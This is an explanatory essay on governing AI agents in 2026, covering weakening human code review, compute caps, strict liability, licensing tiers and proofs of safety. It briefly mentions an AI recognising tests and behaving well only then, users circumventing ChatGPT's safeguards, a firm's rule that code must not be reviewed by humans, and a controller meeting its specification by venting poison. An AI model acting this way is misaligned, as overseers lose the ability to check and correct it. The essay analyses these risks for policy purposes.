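In 2026, companies sold agents to ordinary consumers on a large scale. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September and on December 2 extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Meta sells a competing agent called Muse. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

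That is about 3 percent of the two countries' population, and people who set up an account may not keep using it. Still, these customers connected an AI to their accounts so it could act for them, and a company that offered only advice would have had little to sell them.

Businesses give better evidence because researchers can see what happened to the human check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and attributed at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests, and spending on Claude Code alone had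 reached $856 per developer per month.

The company normally had a colleague review each change before merging it, which is the coding equivalent of approving an action. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company did not slow down to match its reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
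|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This is the erosion that Branwen predicted. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so it doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so other firms may have moved more slowly.

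Evidence from public projects supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate of human review fell below 30 percent. It had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

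Some companies have deliberately stopped having humans check their agents' work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### More code, slightly more software

If agents were as superior as this suggests, their users would be releasing far more software. Demirer and colleagues tested this on data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared people who adopted an AI product with similar developers a year earlier. They measured commits, which are saved batches of changes, and releases, which are versions published for others to use. Each figure below is the extra gain from that generation of product.

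| Product | What the person does | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Accepts or rejects each suggestion | +36% | +10% |
| Supervised agent | Watches the work and approves changes | +109% | +20% |
| Autonomous agent | Reviews the finished pull request | +34% | Not measured |

Their explanation is that people still have to review changes, decide what to build and prepare a release, and extra code is little help with those tasks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one, they replace each other easily.

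A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive that is. If the amount of code grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when code alone rises by 1 percent. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. The full model applies a similar formula at every stage from writing code to releasing it, so the gains shrink at each stage.

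These results allow a rough estimate of how much output developers would lose by using only tool AI. A developer who would make 100 commits and 100 releases without AI would make 136 commits and 110 releases with autocomplete, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Adding a supervised agent raises these to 245 and 130. Giving up the agent would thus reduce commits by about 45 percent but releases by only about 15 percent.

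The estimate could be too high or too low. The autocomplete figures come from 2022, and a tool with a current model could write whole programs for a person to inspect, so it would fall less far behind agents. But the agent figures end in December 2025, and agents have improved since. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. He et al. found no such extra gain for AI users after new models came out, though by then their company had few developers who did not use AI to compare them with.

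A bigger reason for caution is that the tax is small only because people still do the other stages, such as review and release. Waiting for them slows companies that use agents almost as much as companies that use tools. This delay gives companies a reason to automate those stages too, and a company using agents that did so could gain a much larger advantage over one using tools.

The tax can also be larger for one developer than for society. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of them. If developers are largely competing for the same users, each has a strong reason to use agents, yet users would lose little if every developer used tools instead. A common rule would then hurt a developer much less than giving up agents alone. However, the finding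 covers only consumer applications soon after launch and leaves out the software that businesses write for themselves.

### Where tools can still compete

Like boxed oracles, tools are at little disadvantage to agents when a decision is big and slow, such as where to build a factory or the other strategic choices that Drexler described. They also compete well when the user needs only an answer. Someone who wants to read a foreign contract needs a translation, and an agent's ability to send email doesn't improve it. A forecast or a diagnosis can be just as useful from an AI that can't act, if a person would have to make the next decision anyway.

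Tool-only AI is at the greatest disadvantage in work made of many quick steps, such as testing and correcting a program or trading within fractions of a second. In trading, a pure tool is plainly uncompetitive. In programming, the figures so far suggest that using one moderately reduces the output of finished software, but companies have already accepted less human review to avoid delays, and few would go back to approving every step unless their rivals did too.

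Personal assistants are an intermediate case. A person planning a trip may let an AI compare 200 flights and hotels, and would lose perhaps a minute by approving the payment. A developer could require that approval without losing many customers, but if it also required approval for every search, most people would find it quicker to book the trip themselves.

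## A legal limit that would leave only tool AI

Buyers have mostly chosen agents, so tool AI would probably need help from the law wherever the two compete. The fullest plan for this is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that could replace people wholesale, while leaving those companies a large and profitable business in tools.

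Aguirre's target is AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A highly autonomous system carries out long tasks or takes complex actions without much human oversight. A highly general one handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. A highly intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. Many useful systems lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-4 was general, but Aguirre counts it as neither expert nor autonomous. He thinks people can manage systems like these. The full combination worries him most because it makes people so effective, and a machine that had it could take over their work entirely.

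Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Developers could not avoid the rules by releasing a chatbot that needs only a few more lines of code to become an agent, but regulators would have to judge the underlying model as well as the product.

### Counting and capping computation

The computation used to train a model is measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Aguirre would make developers report the total for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. They would at first submit good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate to each output.

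His count is broader than the training figure that developers usually give, because it includes every computation that could have changed the output. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to write training data for a small one that takes only 10^25. The small model's total is at least 8.1 × 10^26. If a product combines the small model with an unrelated model that took 3 × 10^26, the product's total is at least 1.11 × 10^27.

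That product would be illegal, because Aguirre would cap the compute that goes into any output at 10^27 FLOP. He would also limit a system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the speed limit equals about 100,000 of these chips working together. Governments could adjust both caps.

Enforcement would rely on hardware in the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, so governments could impose requirements through a handful of firms. Phones already contain hardware that lets their owners lock them remotely after a theft. Similar hardware could limit an AI chip to a licensed amount of computation, and a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the next license. The hardware could also help locate a chip. If a chip replies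 to a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 kilometers from the sender, because signals can't travel faster than light.

Aguirre concedes that a compute cap probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption unless the cap is quite low, so he relies on it mainly to rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The cap also helps tool AI indirectly. A system built from many small parts that people can inspect may take more engineering than one huge network trained with massive computation, so limiting the huge network makes the inspectable system more competitive.

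### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability does more to favor tools. In the United States, someone harmed by a product like this would usually have to prove that its maker was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems with all three properties, so their developers would have to pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. Courts already treat some "abnormally dangerous" activities this way, such as transporting explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any responsible company. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

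A developer could qualify for a safe harbor, and return to ordinary liability, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe and controllable, or that the system used at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps. Showing anything other than low computation use would require a safety case, a documented argument that an agency or an accredited auditor approves.

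A hypothetical company is choosing whether to sell an agent or a tool. The agent would earn $100 million a year before damages and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $4 billion. The tool would earn $70 million and has a 0.1 percent chance of a similar accident. In this example, victims can prove fault under ordinary liability one time in ten.

| | Agent | Tool |
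|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | $100 million | $70 million |
| Expected harm to others | $40 million | $4 million |
| Expected profit under ordinary liability | $96 million | $69.6 million |
| Expected profit under Aguirre's rule | $60 million | $69.6 million |

The company sells the agent under ordinary liability but switches to the tool under Aguirre's rule. The rule binds its rivals too, so if they also switch to tools, the company may win back customers who would otherwise have bought agents elsewhere. But the rule doesn't ban agents, so if the agent earned $115 million before damages, the company would still sell it and accept the risk.

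Limited wealth can undo the effect. If the company can pay only $1 billion, its expected damages from the agent fall from $40 million to $10 million, and the agent is again the better choice. Joint and several liability helps if another responsible company, such as a cloud provider, can pay the remaining $3 billion. The provider would want about $30 million a year to take on that risk, which brings the agent's profit back to $60 million.

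The company must also believe the danger is real. If its managers think the agent's chance of an accident is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they will expect to pay $4 million and sell the agent anyway. Courts may correct them only after an accident, and lawsuits take years. Aguirre therefore wants judges to be able to halt dangerous training or operation in advance, and he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm. Liability's advantage is speed, since a legislature could clarify the law before regulators had written detailed standards.

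Compute reports could also help people harmed by systems in a safe harbor, who would still have to prove fault. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat a large amount of computation as a sign that harm was foreseeable. A developer that had reported an exceptionally large training run would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

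### Permission to train and release

Aguirre would eventually add a licensing system with five tiers, in which the requirements grow with the number of risky properties:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
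| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm, with a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A general-purpose tool that works at expert level belongs in tier 2, which would still require considerable work from its developer. An agent with the same abilities belongs in tier 3, where the developer would need permission even to train it. Tier 4 systems would be prohibited until an international agreement raised the cap.

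### What the plan would remove in late 2026

When Aguirre wrote, no known model had reached his training cap. Grok 4 was later trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, still listed it as the largest known training run in mid-2026. Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles about every five months, so a developer following the trend would have passed the cap around the beginning of 2026.

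It is unclear whether one did, because developers often keep the figures secret. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027, and it relies on outside estimates when developers publish nothing. Aguirre's broader count makes it more likely that some products already exceed the cap. The cap alone would therefore remove few products at most.

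The speed cap would probably remove none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly half of it to serve users. The half used to serve users is almost nine times Aguirre's limit, but it served around a billion people, and the limit applies to each connected system separately. An ordinary conversation uses a tiny fraction of what the limit allows. A very large team of agents could exceed the limit, because agents that read one another's messages affect one another's outputs and so count as one system.

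The other rules would remove far more. Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are general and autonomous, and so are the leading coding agents. Aguirre classed o3, an earlier OpenAI model, as strongly intelligent, and the agents of late 2026 run on better models, so they almost certainly belong in tier 3. If the plan became law now, the leading developers would have to withdraw or sharply restrict many of their main products until they could guarantee a limited risk of major harm.

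In March 2025, Aguirre's proposed limit would have applied mostly to future products. It would now require rolling back systems that are already deployed, which he warned is exceedingly difficult.

Making an agent ask for approval might not be enough to keep it on sale, because a passive system must have little ability to act alone even after modest modification. A developer could argue that customers can't remove the approval step if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. Aguirre tells regulators to assume that people will strip removable safeguards from any widely available model.

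### A halt instead of a design rule

Another plan sets a much lower limit on training but would leave many of these agents on the market. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name. A 2023 proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

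MIRI's agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

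| | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight of training | From 10^25 FLOP | From 10^22 FLOP |
| Agents built on existing models | Strict liability and tier 3 rules | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Research into better general AI | Mostly allowed | Banned or monitored |

The agreement halts development instead of prescribing a design. It makes exceptions for specific applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so it favors narrow AI over general AI, but not tools over agents. A company could keep selling its present agents, and its rivals would have no new reason to sell tools. The halt would at least slow the rate at which tools fall further behind agents. Waiting for human approval slows a tool down relatively more as AI gets faster, and the agreement also restricts research into faster chips.

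To allow verification, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Running at an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Governments would interview AI researchers, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

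A violation would normally lead to sanctions first. If those failed, countries could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters, and the others could still attack if it began a dangerous project. These terms follow from the belief, restated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

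### Cheaper training wears the caps down

Both plans use computation as a proxy for danger, but it is becoming a less reliable one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and says newer data suggest an even faster decline. At a threefold rate, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 10^26 in two years and 10^24 in a little over six. A developer could then legally train a system as capable as one Aguirre's cap forbids today, even under MIRI's limit.

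Developers can also improve a model without using more training computation in total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the later stage that refines a model. A cap set between the two totals would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

Better hardware also gives inspectors less time to notice a violation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that one site could do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A job that would have taken nearly a year at the largest site of late 2025 would then take a month.

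Aguirre replies that an international agency could lower the cap as methods improve. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, it would have to cut the cap from 10^27 to about 4 × 10^25 within three years. That could force old models off the market even though they had become no more dangerous, unless the agency applied each lower cap only to new training runs. He also admits that computation may eventually become irrelevant and that governments would then need rules based on ability and risk. He defends the caps as a way to gain time and control.

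MIRI's plan would restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they fear that without them even home computers would eventually become dangerous. They note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, may alone have cut the necessary computation sevenfold.

MIRI thinks its restrictions on research are enforceable, partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But it concedes that an entirely different approach could be pursued by a few people with ordinary hardware, who would be much harder to find than a data center. MIRI's limits would probably last longer than Aguirre's, but they would restrict scientific freedom far more, and no one could be certain that the research had stopped.

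### Tools joined into agents

Tools that are safe on their own can form an agent when combined. A small firm might connect a language model that writes plans, a program that runs computer commands and a service that makes payments. Each component might qualify for a safe harbor even though the whole system would not.

Aguirre recommends combining AI components, much as Drexler did, provided that people can monitor the result and remain in control. He answers the objection partly by defining a model as not passive if a modest change would let it act alone. If such a combination caused harm, the model's developer could be jointly liable with the small firm, which would give the developer a reason to watch how its customers use the model.

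He concedes that the properties are hard to separate. An extremely general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent, whatever its developer intended. He suggests training models that are deliberately poor at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both changes would make the tool less useful, so the alignment tax would be higher than that of requiring a person's approval. A developer couldn't simply take the best available model and remove its internet access.

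Combining existing models does not violate MIRI's agreement, because it changes none of their weights. The agreement's technical body would watch for new ways of getting more out of old models and could respond by tightening the limits on training, but tighter limits would not stop a dangerous combination of models already in use. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make monitoring harder. They also relied on the judgment that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of substantially advancing superintelligence, and stronger models have come out since then.

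### A country that stays out

A developer in a country outside the agreement could keep building agents and sell them over the internet. Aguirre proposes that the United States start with its own companies and others that use American-made chips, then negotiate with China and other countries that host AI development or make advanced chips. Countries that refused would lose access to the best hardware, and the United States could lift its pause if others did not follow. He also argues that restraint is in each country's interest because nobody would control a superintelligence, not even the country that built it.

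Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years. They expect most other governments to join a coalition that includes both powers, partly because members could keep and buy AI chips. The coalition would reserve the threat of force for governments that stayed out. As they acknowledge, North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so a similar agreement on AI could fail in the same way.

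Cheating is easier under MIRI's limit, which is lower than Aguirre's. Sixteen H100s would take 2,000 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only two years to reach MIRI's. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

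Chips already in use are a problem for both plans. Aguirre would install the first controls through software updates, but an uncooperative owner could refuse them. For that reason, MIRI wants governments to find the existing chips and put them under guard. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to this. A country could adopt strict liability without waiting for a treaty and apply it to foreign companies that harm its residents, although a court may struggle to collect from a company with no property there.

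### The benefits people would give up

Aguirre thinks tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so a compute cap need not stop that kind of science. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later without more powerful AI, and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people can wait until such AI is safe and still enjoy nearly all of its benefits, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. That argument is strong if the danger is large, but waiting would not help people who will die of those diseases in the meantime.

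Aguirre's argument has some support in software, at least while people still do the review and release work. By the earlier estimate, developers would put out about 15 percent fewer releases if they gave up agents.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the lost benefits, but they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and their proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million may reasonably reject both a decades-long halt and a low compute cap.

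People who disagree about the danger can accept strict liability more easily than a compute cap, because the cost of liability depends on how much harm occurs. If the agent in the example had only a 0.1 percent chance of an accident, its developer would expect to pay $4 million a year and could keep selling it. A compute cap would restrict the agent equally whether or not it was safe.

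## AI systems with proofs of safety

Under Aguirre's plan, a developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is guaranteed to be safe and controllable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes how developers might produce such a guarantee. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, who had already argued that AI would soon make safety proofs feasible.

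Advocates of proofs of safety argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence that a potentially dangerous AI is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof can cover every situation at once, if someone has described the situations and the safe outcomes mathematically.

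### Three parts and a pressure tank

A guaranteed safe system combines the AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

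Suppose a factory uses an AI controller to fill a gas tank that may burst above 10 bar. Every second, the controller reads a pressure gauge and orders the inlet valve to open or close. The engineers' world model consists of four statements:

- The pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar per second while the valve is open.
- It does not rise while the valve is closed.
- Each order takes one second to reach the valve.
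- The gauge is wrong by at most 0.2 bar.

The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The controller signals the valve to close whenever the gauge reads 9 bar or more, and the verifier has to show that this is early enough.

The valve can be open during a given second only if the gauge read less than 9 bar one second before that second began. The true pressure was then below 9.2 bar. It could rise by 0.3 bar while the order was on its way and by another 0.3 bar while the valve was open. If the tank starts at low pressure with the valve closed, the pressure therefore always stays below

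9 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 9.8 bar

If the controller didn't order the valve closed until the gauge read 9.5 bar, the same sum would give 10.3 bar, and the verifier would reject the controller. The controller could be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier would only have to prove that the network orders the valve closed at every reading of 9 bar or more.

Engineers who know less about a system have to give up more performance to guarantee its safety. If they knew only that the pressure rises by at most 1 bar per second, the controller would have to close the valve at 7.8 bar, and the factory would lose about a fifth of the tank's usable pressure range.

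A mistake in the world model is worse. If a fire heats the tank, the pressure rises while the valve is closed, and the tank may burst even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per second and an ε of one in a billion, the guarantee for a full year is about 97 percent. With an ε of one in a million, it is practically zero, although the tank may well survive. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup, which here could be a relief valve.

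The specification can fail too. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies it but is useless. If the controller could also vent gas, it might keep the pressure low by releasing poison into the street. The engineers would have to think of both problems and add a requirement for each.

### What proof cost before AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the alignment tax to shrink as developers reuse specifications and verification tools. If, for example, the first specifications and tools cost $100 million, and each system then costs $1 million to verify, compared with $5 million to test thoroughly, verification becomes cheaper in total after 25 systems. But somebody has to pay the first $100 million, and experience suggests that the initial work is hard.

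The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. By 2009 its developers had proved that its C code matches a precise description of what the kernel should do. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group responsible for the proof, gives these figures:

| Measure | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
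| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code |
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C |
| Size of the proof | 200,000 lines |
| Total work | About 25 person-years |
| Estimated work to do it again | Less than 10 person-years |
| Errors found in the C code | 160, of which 144 came to light during verification |

About 20 of the 25 person-years went into the proof and its tools, and only about two into designing and writing the kernel. At $200,000 per person-year, the whole project would have cost $5 million, or almost $670 per verified line.

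The finished kernel took 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned code, although the proof did not yet cover this fast version. In Hubinger's terms, the doubt was about the cost of building such a system rather than its performance.

Changes could also require a lot of work. Adding a small independent feature took less than a week of extra proof work, but one change that affected less than 5 percent of the code undermined assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. That would be a serious problem for AI developers, who update their products far more often than most people update a kernel.

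The proof did not cover the assembly code or the code that starts the machine, and it assumed that the hardware works correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### A government program changes course

If a company paid for the first general verification tools, rivals who used them later would also benefit, which is a good reason for a government to pay. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set up a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director.

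*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, restates ARIA's original aim. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". The demonstration was thus meant as a step toward a norm or a mandate.

ARIA also planned a new machine-learning organization. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from June of that year, offered £18 million to a single team. The team would keep advanced AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with proofs of safety. Only a British nonprofit could receive the money, and it needed strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the technology served humanity. A company could take part by creating a separate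 nonprofit. The team also had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere and would have had only 2026 and 2027 to do the work.

ARIA cancelled this part before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the new team was supposed to create, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA had decided that it didn't need to fund the AI that would write safety proofs, so the cancellation is no evidence that the proofs themselves had failed.

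The £18 million went to open-source tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check what the agents have proved. Ammann, who became the program's director, says the program also changed direction because an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's main example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program was inviting teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacked the results.

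Verified firewalls need much less coordination than gatekeepers. A grid operator can install a verified firewall for its own protection whatever other operators do, but a gatekeeper protects the public only if all the developers of the most powerful AI accept it. A gatekeeper mandate may still be possible, but a government program built around the idea stopped counting on one.

### Proofs became cheap

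Dalrymple's expectation about commercial AI was largely right. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models can write proofs for real software, using 849 proof tasks from eight verified projects, including operating systems and storage systems. Each task kept the specifications but removed the human proofs, which averaged 54 lines per task. The model had to write a new proof that an automatic checker would accept.

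Human experts often divide a long proof into intermediate results called lemmas. In the easier version of the test, models could see which lemmas the experts had used and could rely on them. In the harder version, models had to find their own way. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had these results:

| Tasks | Proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 849, with human lemmas | 94% | $13.65 |
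| The 460 whose human proofs used lemmas, with the lemmas removed | 87% | $52 |
| The hardest project, with the lemmas removed | 41% | $96 |

Memorization doesn't explain the results, since Opus 4.5 still succeeded 93 percent of the time on 157 tasks from a project that was not yet public when the models were trained. AI models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished. Progress was fast. OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven months before Opus 4.5, had proved only 17 percent of the tasks with a similar coding agent, and Opus 4.5 is now a year old.

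The seL4 developers wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, or five to six lines an hour. At that rate, 54 lines would take about ten hours and cost about $1,000 at $100 an hour, roughly 70 times what Opus 4.5 cost per task. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different proof languages and the seL4 team had to invent many of its tools. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, Opus 4.5 would still cost about one-seventh as much.

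Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026 its Claude models, working largely on their own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A separate Anthropic timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, dates the work to August 7–17 and reports that no step remained unproved.

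The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant for the same task. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what computer-checked proof can now do. The models produced about 6 billion tokens (word fragments). At an assumed $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, less than the seL4 estimate for one person-year.

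However, AI has also made unverified software cheaper. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 100,000-line program that AI agents wrote for $20,000, or 20 cents a line. At that price, a 30-line function would cost $6, and a proof for $14 to $52 would cost about two to nine times as much as the code. For comparison, the seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Verification may therefore still impose a high alignment tax in relative terms, even though verified and unverified products have both become much cheaper.

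Yang and colleagues also doubt that many developers will spend tens or hundreds of dollars on a function each time they edit it. One failed attempt at a proof cost more than $500.

### The parts that stayed expensive

Fermat's Last Theorem was an ideal case for AI. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement for centuries, and it needs no world model because it concerns only numbers. Yang's models also started from human-written specifications, so the test did not measure whether AI could write good ones. The specifications they were given averaged about 500 lines per task and more than 2,000 in the hardest project.

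When proofs are easy to produce, the specification matters more. Nobody has to read 13 million lines of proof, because a proof checker will reject any false step. But the checker will also accept a valid proof that a system meets a bad specification, and that system will reliably do the wrong thing. As Ammann points out, people must concentrate their checking on the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

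Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates differ. An AI assistant might well have noticed that the tank controller could vent poison into the street. But people still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it. A better theorem prover can't settle a disagreement between a factory owner and the people living next door about whether one burst in 10,000 years is acceptable.

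A world model for a general assistant is also hard to write. Engineers can describe a tank in a few lines, but an assistant that advises millions of people affects the world through their reactions, which the model would have to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest allowing for a whole range of possible behavior instead of predicting it. That works for a factory operator who can only press three buttons. For a general assistant, the range would have to include readers who misuse harmless advice, and then perhaps only an assistant that never answers could be proved safe.

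Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Proponents of safety proofs reply that a dangerous AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This reply is only partly convincing. An AI can do harm with a single plan that works, while a verifier must consider every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret. Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), judged that sound world models remained hard to build.

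Some important properties may have no adequate formal statement. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

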